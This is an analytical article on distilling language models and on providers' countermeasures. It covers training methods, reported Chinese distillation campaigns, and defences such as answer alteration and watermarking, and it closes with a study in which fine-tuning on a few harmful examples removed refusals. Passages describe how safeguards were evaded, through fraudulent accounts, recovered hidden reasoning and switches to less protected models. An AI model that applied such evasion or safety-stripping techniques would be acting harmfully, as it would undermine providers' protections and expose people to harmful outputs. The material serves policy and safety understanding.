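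| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made both models worse at facts, but they copied ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on the most data also did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. ChatGPT itself gave a list again 83% of the time when asked for a second answer. Crowd workers who did not know a subject could easily have mistaken a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

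Gudibande and colleagues attributed the lower scores to the mismatch between chatty training data and a test that calls for short answers. They also suggested that training a model on facts it hasn't already learned may teach it to guess. In their view, fine-tuning mainly brings out what the base model has already learned, so a better base model helps more than further imitation. But a student can get much closer to its teacher on one narrow kind of question, as the last row of the table shows.

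### What reasoning traces changed

In 2023, student models mostly learned from short answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) introduced an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning, called traces, and its developers trained smaller models on its outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Qwen learned from about 800,000 selected samples.

A trace gives the student much more to learn from. In the tax example, the answer to "Must this client pay in instalments?" is a single word, but a trace would show how to apply the ceiling, subtract the deduction, calculate the tax and compare it with the threshold.

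Training on another model's answers later worked much better than it had in 2023. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, while the same kind of model trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. A similar comparison by Mistral found a much smaller difference, 60.71 against 58.91.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether a student learns new methods or only becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve. It gave models up to 256 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. A 7-billion-weight student of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had gained methods the base model lacked. By the same measure, reinforcement learning without a teacher did not extend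 the range of problems the base model could solve. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that distilled models also tried different approaches to a problem more often.

DeepSeek published its reasoning traces, but many developers of closed models hide theirs. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tested a workaround on GPT-5.6 Luna, which returned only its final responses. A separate model reconstructed plausible reasoning from each question and response. A student trained on both the responses and the reconstructed reasoning scored 8.9 points higher on school mathematics and 6.4 points higher on harder problems than one trained on the responses alone. The reconstructing model had learned from other teachers, so not all of the gain can be attributed to Luna.

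Even visible reasoning may matter less than people think. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls frontier models' outputs an efficient way to get a model to start reasoning, but doubts that they drive most of the model's later progress. natolambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also sees their main use in the earlier stages of training.

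### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way to give the student feedback on its own text using only finished answers from the teacher. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), adds a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It begins as a copy of the student with an extra output, which gives each answer a score D. The two models train against each other on the objective

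max over G, min over D: E[−ln σ(D(y) − D(G(x)))]

where G is the student, G(x) is its answer to the request x, y is the teacher's answer, and σ is the same function as in preference optimisation. Suppose the discriminator gives the teacher's letter a score of 2 and the student's letter 0. The expression is then −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If both letters score the same, it is 0.69. Training the discriminator lowers this value by widening the gap between the scores, and training the student raises it by producing letters that score higher.

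The procedure had three stages:

1. The researchers took 200,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and collected an answer to each from GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model.
2. In a warm-up of one pass through the data, the student trained on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way, while the discriminator practised telling the two apart.
3. In two further passes, the student wrote eight answers to each request. The discriminator's scores served as rewards for GRPO, and the discriminator kept training on the student's latest answers.

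For Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from 2024, this took about 30 hours on 16 data-centre GPUs.

Warming up both the student and the discriminator improved the results. With the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the full method scored 50.8 on the main chat test, compared with 49.7 without the student's warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Ordinary training on the answers scored 49.2. Chi and colleagues explain that if the student starts too far from the teacher, the discriminator can tell them apart too easily to give useful feedback. The discriminator also has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

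Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 50.0 to 52.1 with GAD and to 50.6 with ordinary training, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. In almost every comparison, human judges preferred the GAD students to the alternatives more than half the time. The student from ordinary training shared more exact phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so copying the wording more closely did not make the answers better.

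### Why a higher chat score does not mean equal ability

To produce the score, GPT-4o writes its own answer to each request, then marks both answers out of 10. If the tested model's answer gets S and GPT-4o's gets R, the score is 100 · S / (S + R), so 50 means the two are equal. This formula squeezes the results into a narrow range. If GPT-4o's answer gets 8, a score of 51.7 means a mark of 8.56 and a score of 52.1 means 8.70, so the student leads its teacher by only about 0.14 of a mark. By the same calculation, an untrained model with only 3 billion weights, which scored 45.8, is less than two marks behind GPT-5-Chat.

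These chat requests are also too easy to show differences between the models. On the 80 Vicuna questions, the student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 50.0 before any distillation, and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 49.9. Since they were already nearly tied, a tie after distillation is weak evidence of what the student learned.

Length may also have helped the GAD student's score. On the main test, its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the untrained student. GPT-4o graded the answers under instructions to consider the level of detail, which could favour longer ones. Chi and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable answer lengths, which favours lucky results.

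Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained their own GAD students and had three open-weight models grade the same answers. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.1, 41.5 or 42.4, depending on the judge. GAD raised the score under all three judges, by 0.6 to 2.7 points, but such scores cannot show how close a student is to its teacher.

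### Later methods

Chen and colleagues removed the discriminator. Their method, SODA, collects one answer to each request from the untrained student and pairs it with the teacher's answer. After a short warm-up, it applies direct preference optimisation, with the teacher's answer preferred and the student's original answer rejected. This trains the student to move away from its original answers as well as to copy the teacher's. The table gives scores on the main chat test, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7.

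| Student | Untrained | Ordinary training | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across four student models and four tests, SODA scored 0.9 points higher than GAD on average. But Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from its original paper instead of rerunning the method, so SODA's shorter training time is a stronger argument for it than its scores. Training Qwen2.5-7B took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD on the same hardware.

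The rejected answers need to come from the student. Using another model's answers lowered the 3-billion-weight Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately bad answers lowered it to 47.7. SODA also assumes that the teacher's answer is always better, an assumption that becomes less safe as the student gets stronger.

Ma and colleagues kept GAD's discriminator but changed its training data. GAD trains it only on the student's latest answers, so it can lose the ability to detect a mistake that the student has temporarily stopped making. Their version keeps 4,096 recent comparisons and draws half of each training batch from them.

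Mixing the student's older answers with its current ones steadies the rewards. Suppose the teacher opens letters with "Under" 80% of the time and "Thank" 20% of the time, while the current student does the reverse. In theory, the best discriminator scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant. "Under" therefore scores ln 4 − ln 0.25 = 2.77 higher than "Thank". If the student recently used each opening half the time, mixing in an equal number of those older answers gives student probabilities of 35% and 65%, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. "Under" still scores higher, but one unusual batch has less influence on the rewards.

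Using older comparisons raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and judge. The discriminator did worse than chance once during a training run, compared with six times under GAD. Nobody has tested this method and SODA under the same judge, so we don't know which improves more on GAD.

### Grading the student against a rubric

A discriminator's score measures how good an answer is but doesn't identify what is wrong with it. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this score with a rubric that the teacher writes. For each question, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and writes 4 to 12 weighted criteria. It then checks each student answer against the criteria, with the answer's source hidden. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If naming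 the statute and applying the new ceiling each had a weight of 5 and a clear next step had a weight of 2, a letter that missed only the ceiling would earn 7/12, or 0.58.

The student was Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason at length first. The teacher was GPT-5.2-chat. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the GPQA science questions.

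| Test | Untrained student | GAD | Rubric method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, answering directly | 24.2 | 27.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| AIME, reasoning first | 70.4 | 70.7 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| GPQA, answering directly | 35.7 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 78.7 |
| GPQA, reasoning first | 53.6 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 78.7 |

Most of the 41-point gain in the first row probably came from ability that the student already had and learned to use in its direct answers, rather than from mathematical skill transferred from the teacher. The untrained student scored 70.4% when it reasoned first, more than the trained student scored without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, the gain was 5 points, or one or two more of the 30 AIME problems. GAD did much worse here than the chat scores would suggest, perhaps because the discriminator could easily tell a weak student's mathematics from the teacher's.

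The teacher's answers also contributed less than its grading. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics from the questions alone, the student still reached 60.8% on AIME. When GPT-5.2 only gave each answer an overall mark, the student reached 62.5%. With one teacher answer instead of four, the student reached only 47.1%, probably because the rubric then penalised other valid solutions.

With an open-weight teacher, the rubric method also did better than training on the teacher's token probabilities, averaging 45.9% on four mathematics competitions against 32.8%. In a separate check, the rubric scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, while the teacher's token probabilities did so about 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher tended to assign higher probability to fluent but wrong reasoning than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. Withholding token probabilities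 therefore does not prevent effective distillation as long as customers can ask the model to grade answers. The whole procedure cost an estimated $1,500 in API calls.

### Which abilities transfer

Style is the easiest thing to copy. In 2023, models trained on a closed model's answers learned when to use lists and how long to make their answers. Later methods did better than ordinary training on similar chat tests.

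Narrow tasks can also transfer well if the teacher is clearly better at them. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with fewer than a billion weights to summarise and label text, using two open-weight teachers of equal size. On summaries, the teacher that reasoned before answering scored 88.6 and its student scored 75.1. The other teacher scored 68.8 and its student scored 56.9, which was no real improvement on the untrained model. On labelling, the teachers tied and their students had similar scores.

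In mathematics, the student's gains depend on whether it is trained on the teacher's reasoning. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning learned to solve problems that their base models could not. GAD and the rubric method reward the student's own answers, so they may have the same limit as ordinary reinforcement learning, which mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. The small gains on AIME with reasoning switched on fit this explanation.

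For coding, a teacher's records of reading files, running commands and fixing errors are useful training data. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 such records from two open-weight teachers. Students trained on them resolved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI no longer supports, and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. The format of the records can matter as much as their quality. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that successful records from Claude improved a student, but those from OpenAI's o3-mini made it worse. O3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate turns, and the student learned to reason without ever acting. Joining the turns fixed the problem.

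Training on records of a teacher model's work as an agent can bring a capable student close to the teacher's performance. *CyberForge* (2026) used 1,194 records from GPT-5.4-mini to train Google's Gemma 4 models to deal with software vulnerabilities. The 31-billion-parameter student's score rose from 58.0% to 72.7%, within 1.3 points of the teacher's. A 12-billion-parameter student's score rose only from 8.7% to 16.7%. The smallest student learned just 14% of what the teacher could do and the student's base model could not, and it could no longer solve any of the nine tasks it had solved before training.

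Some of the improvement did not need a teacher. When *CyberForge* trained students on their own successful attempts, students of every size improved, but those trained by GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.4 to 6.7 points higher on a second test. The attempts have to succeed, though. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), training on a teacher's failed attempts left the student at 46.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 47.9%. A teacher's successful attempts cover only the situations it encountered, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) concludes that students also need guidance in situations they reach themselves.

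Broad knowledge transfers worst. Training on the general conversations of 2023 lowered factual scores, and the rubric method gained at most 1.5 points on GPQA, where the teacher was far ahead. A few hundred thousand answers contain only a small part of what a large model learned from its training data. Gudibande and colleagues estimated that matching ChatGPT across all subjects from a weaker base model would take a dataset closer in size to the pretraining data.

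### What the tax firm could expect

Client letters are a promising case for distillation, because the task is narrow and style matters. The firm could put the new ceiling and the house rules in the closed model's prompt, have it answer several thousand typical questions, discard the letters that fail the firm's checks, and train the student model on the rest. The student should still receive the current tax rules with each request.

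To find out what the teacher contributed, the firm should run its 40 test cases on the untrained student with the same prompt and documents. It should also train a second copy of the student on the partners' old letters, after correcting the ceiling. If either does as well as the student trained on the closed model's answers, the firm doesn't need those answers. Otherwise, it should read the provider's terms first. When Taori and colleagues released Alpaca, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

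## Can a provider stop others from copying its model?

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it considers this traffic a breach of its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

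In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
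| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million. They cover different periods, so they can't show how fast the practice grew, and better detection may explain part of the increase. The Alibaba figure is consistent with an earlier one. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba, according to Lawfare. If both counts use the same method, at least 122 million more followed in the next eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported.

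Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed them the answers, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Even so, the exchange counts are large compared with the 52,000 answers used to train Alpaca or the 800,000 samples used to train DeepSeek-R1's student models. But an agent may need many requests for one task. At 100 requests per task, 151 million exchanges would cover about 1.5 million tasks.

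Anthropic based its February attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases what other companies had seen on their own services. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to keep American export controls on advanced chips.

### The agencies' advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader claim on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they call distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and "not merely a supplement". They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

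They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core. Scale shows how much effort the companies made, but the effect of distillation depends on how much worse their models would be without the American models' answers.

Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, appeared in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared in August and September, after the period the agencies give. The original versions of V3 and R1 can't have learned from these later models, though the updated versions that DeepSeek went on to release may have learned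 from some of them.

The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted cost of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That may be true, but the distilled data for the original V3 could only have come from older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The details on Moonshot are also open to question. The list of Moonshot's teachers includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the Moonshot traffic it examined went mostly to Opus models, and it names Fable as a target only in its account of Zhipu. Both accounts could be right, but they don't confirm each other on Moonshot's use of Fable.

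### Replies and outside estimates

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

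No independent estimate shows how much the campaigns helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Just Security concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", which is a much weaker claim than the agencies'. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic wrote in February that running such campaigns at scale takes advanced chips, so answers from Claude can't have replaced computing power.

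The experiments on distillation suggest that it helps a lot in mathematics and coding but only a little in broad knowledge, and coding agents improved even without a teacher model. A large laboratory with its own strong models could therefore benefit from Claude's answers and still make most of its progress through other work.

### Blocking accounts

The most direct defence is to stop answering users suspected of copying the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to recognise distillation traffic, and tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together. It can also require users to verify their identity. These measures made distillation campaigns harder to run but didn't end them. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon continued through another group.

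Stronger safeguards on one model may also lead distillers to switch to another. Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but eventually gave up because the safeguards interfered too much. By Anthropic's account, it then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, both of which Zhipu's staff thought were less well protected.

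Honest customers can also look suspicious. In February, Anthropic listed the typical signs of distillation as very high volume in a few areas, highly repetitive requests, and subjects that are valuable for training. A tax firm that sends thousands of similar requests in the weeks before a deadline shows at least the first two. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are distilling, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. An identity check would take those honest customers a little time, but secretly giving them worse answers would be a much more serious penalty.

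### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also return less information with each answer. Restricting token probabilities blocks the methods that need them, but a student model can still learn from finished text. Reasoning traces are especially useful for training a student, so many providers no longer show them in full. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI returns only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

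Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic reports that some of the accused companies recovered hidden reasoning from Claude, and that it has since strengthened its protections. The final response also remains visible and may contain a full explanation. Another model can fill in plausible reasoning for a student model to learn from, as the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna showed.

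Honest customers find it harder to audit a model's answers when they see only a summary of its reasoning. If a firm uses GPT-6 Luna to calculate a client's tax and the result is wrong, the firm would want to see which step was wrong, but the summary may leave that step out.

### Altering the answers

A third measure the agencies recommend is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested several ways of doing this six months before the advisory.

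The teacher was Qwen3-14B, standing in for a closed model, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, of which 3,000 were in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 in general subjects. He then altered copies of this dataset in nine ways and trained a new student on each copy, using the same LoRA settings every time:

- For paraphrasing, another model rewrote every answer, at three strengths.
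- For planted errors, the teacher replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of its answers with plausible wrong ones.
- For truncation, the answer stopped after 512 or 1,024 tokens.
- For removal of reasoning, only the final result remained, or only the program itself for a coding question.

The table shows the strongest version of each. MATH-500 and HumanEval+ give the percentage of mathematics and programming problems solved, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The last column shows how the same alteration affected the teacher's own answers, calculated from the losses Jiang reports.

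| Alteration | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher as users see it, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 |
| Errors in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 |

Paraphrasing didn't hurt the student, probably because a reworded correct solution is still correct. Planted errors lowered the conversation score but had almost no effect on mathematics or programming. With 500 problems, a score near 68% has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences in the first column could be due to chance. The rise from 91.5% to 93.9% in programming is a difference of only four problems out of 164.

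Removing the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score by more than half but did not hurt its programming. Jiang suggests that a program includes its own steps, so a student can learn the method from the code. A bare answer such as "42" doesn't show the method, and training on thousands of them may teach the student to skip the steps it used to write out.

That result is odd because the teacher's own score dropped from 78.4% to 12.6%, even though deleting the working from a finished solution should not change its final answer. Either the procedure lost many of the answers or the scoring program failed to recognise them. If the student trained on similarly damaged answers, part of its decline may come from the damage rather than the missing reasoning. The teacher also ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so Jiang removed working that an ordinary reader would see. Commercial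 providers hide an internal trace and usually still show an explanation, which should inconvenience honest users less than Jiang's method but also give the model less protection.

The student was already a capable model, and the comparison omits its scores before training. If it learned little from the teacher, no alteration could have reduced that gain much. Teacher and student also came from the same model family, which may make distillation easier. On the other hand, Jiang assumed a very simple distiller who asks each question once and trains on every answer without checking it. A distiller who filtered out wrong answers would lose even less to planted errors.

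These results weaken the case for the agencies' advice, because the subtle alterations didn't work and the only one that did was obvious. A provider could reduce the harm to honest users by altering only the answers it sends to suspected accounts, but it would then have to detect those accounts accurately. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. If that customer were a tax firm that used the model to write 1,000 client letters, and 5% of the answers contained planted errors, about 50 clients would get wrong advice.

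### Antidistillation sampling

A more precise approach is to choose tokens that most impair a student model trained on them while affecting the reader as little as possible. Savani and colleagues proposed one such method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025, and Libon and colleagues later tested it under different assumptions.

The provider runs a small proxy model of its own, as a guess at what the student will be like. It makes a slightly worse copy of the proxy by moving the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss on some task, such as mathematics. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original proxy does, then training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. The provider raises the logits of such tokens:

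z = ln p(teacher) + λ · d

Here d is the difference between the log probabilities of the worse copy and the original, divided by the size of the step. λ sets the strength of the defence. The defence works like proxy-tuning but with the opposite aim. Suppose the teacher gives "Under" a probability of 70% and "Thank" 30%, and d is 1 for "Thank" and 0 for "Under". With λ at 0.5, the odds of "Thank" rise by a factor of 1.65, and its probability becomes 41%.

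The defence also makes the teacher's answers worse for users, because the teacher now sometimes outputs a token it otherwise wouldn't have. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% at a setting that lowered the teacher's by about 20%. Libon and colleagues concentrate on settings at which the teacher still solves at least 70% of the problems. Customers who pay for a frontier model might find even the smallest of these losses hard to accept.

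### How many queries does the copier have?

The original test assumed that the distiller asks each question once and uses whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little until it specifies the attacker's query budget, data budget and interface profile. The query budget is the number of requests the attacker can send, and the data budget is the number of different prompts available. The interface profile covers what the API accepts and returns, and any processing the provider does in between.

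The prompt and query budgets differ because good prompts are hard to produce, while sending the same one again costs only the price of a call. With 10,000 queries, someone who has 5,000 prompts can send each one twice, but someone who has 20,000 has to choose which ones to send.

The experiments used small open-weight models and were limited to 5,231 GSM8K problems. Ordinary clean-up of the collected answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. Allowing more queries recovered most of the rest at the defence's milder settings. Allowing one optional input feature that some commercial APIs offer nearly cancelled the defence at every setting that left the teacher usable.

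They also propose a way to set an evaluation's query budget. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest users to ask again, so the attacker should be allowed at least as many queries as those users need. If the altered model solves 70% of problems and each attempt is independent, a user needs an average of 1/0.7, or 1.43, queries per problem, which comes to about 7,500 queries for 5,231 problems. A stronger defence justifies a larger budget. At the stronger settings they examined, a budget set this way restored nearly all of the student's accuracy.

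This calculation assumes that the user can tell a wrong answer from a right one. A distiller working on school mathematics can check answers against a key, but the tax firm has no key for a client's letter and would send it with the mistake in it. Such a defence could therefore harm the firm more than the distillers it is meant to stop.

Libon and colleagues studied one defence on one kind of task, so their results don't rule out a better method, but they show why a provider or a regulator should be wary of a reported success. They argue that a defence that fails against a slightly more persistent attacker can be worse than none if people rely on it and stop looking for something better. Some alterations are already in commercial use. According to the same paper, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API silently added made-up tool definitions to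 some requests.

### A version that costs ordinary users nothing

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS), Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) change the random numbers a model uses to pick tokens, but not the model's probabilities. Software normally draws new random numbers for every answer. With LADS, the provider computes them from a secret key, the approximate meaning of the question, and how many times that account has asked about the subject.

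Suppose the tax firm asks for two letters about the deduction. The count changes from one to two, so the second letter uses new random numbers, and the firm sees the same variety and quality as before. Now suppose a distiller has 50 accounts and each asks for its first letter about the deduction. All 50 letters use the same random numbers, so if the requests are identical, the letters are too, and the distiller has paid 50 times for one example.

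In the simplest case, where there is only one request to make, K accounts that each make T requests collect K · T answers but only T different ones. The gap between a student's error on its training data and on new data normally shrinks like

1/√(K · T)

but under LADS it shrinks only like

1/√T

With 50 accounts making 200 requests each, the distiller gets 200 different answers instead of 10,000, and the expected gap is about seven times (√50) as large. When the questions vary, the effect depends on how many clearly different questions the task contains.

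Diao and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher and three students with 7 or 8 billion weights. The students did worse on mathematics and programming than students trained on normally sampled answers. They also tested the method on image generators, with requests spread over 50 accounts, and the student again did worse.

The protection applies to many accounts asking similar questions. It hinders a student less if the student needs only one good answer to each of many different questions, because each answer is still as good as the teacher can make it. The promise to honest users assumes that each user has one account. An office that gives each employee a separate account might notice that colleagues who ask for the same thing get the same text.

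### Watermarks that survive in the student

A watermark can help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two each time the model generates a token, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but the provider can count how often a text uses the favoured tokens.

A watermark in a model's output can pass to a student model trained on that output. According to Diao and colleagues, Sander and colleagues called such watermarks "radioactive" because traces remained detectable in models fine-tuned on watermarked text, even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked. A later method, antidistillation fingerprinting, adds a pattern designed to leave such traces.

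Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured half 50% of the time and a student trained on watermarked answers uses it 52% of the time. In one letter of 250 tokens, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, which would hide the 2-point difference. In 10,000 tokens, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, a quarter of the difference. The provider therefore needs plenty of text from the suspected model, which is easy to get if the model is on sale or has open weights.

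Most watermarks change the model's choice of words a little, so they have some downside for honest users, though it should be far smaller than that of planted errors. Finding a watermark's trace in the student model also doesn't establish how the answers reached it. People publish a great deal of AI-written text, and a company that collected it from the web could inherit a watermark without opening an account. Still, a test that outside experts could repeat would be better evidence than today's attributions, which depend largely on the provider's private records.

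### Contracts and government measures

A provider's terms of service, including any ban on training competing models, apply to customers who accept them. Such terms are harder to enforce against a company in another country that signed up under a false name, and they may not bind someone who bought the model's answers from a third party. Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained partly on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries between users and the model.

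Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign without authorisation, typically made possible by fraud. Using stolen payment cards or access keys is a criminal matter whatever the thief does with the answers. If a company pays for the answers honestly and trains on them, it is much less clear what law it breaks, beyond breaching its contract with the provider.

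The US government's published response so far has mostly been warnings and coordination. In his memo of April 23, Kratsios accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the memo came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing. According to ASIS International, the White House planned to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

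Just Security reported that OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, gave the same committee recommendations for countering what he called a campaign to steal and subvert American AI. The September advisory added technical advice on detecting suspicious use, altering responses and sharing information between companies. Neither the memo nor the advisory creates a new offence or requires providers to do anything. The Next Web expects talk of sanctions to follow, because governments often publish such detailed accusations first.

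The tax firm isn't involved in these disputes, but the same terms may apply to it. If it wants to train a small model on letters written by a closed model, it should get the provider's written permission or use an open-weight teacher whose licence allows it. It should also buy access from the provider or an established host, because some cheap resellers keep and sell their customers' conversations, which here would include the clients' tax affairs.

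## Does adaptation through an interface weaken safety training?

Developers usually train a model before release to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with fraud, and to avoid harming or deceiving people. The results of this safety training are stored in the weights. Providers of closed models often add safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers that check requests and answers on the provider's servers. A customer's prompt changes neither the weights nor these safeguards, but fine-tuning changes the weights, and distillation produces a separate model that runs without the provider's classifiers.

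### Refusals after fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how often two models followed harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model. Their test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage rated 5.

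| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
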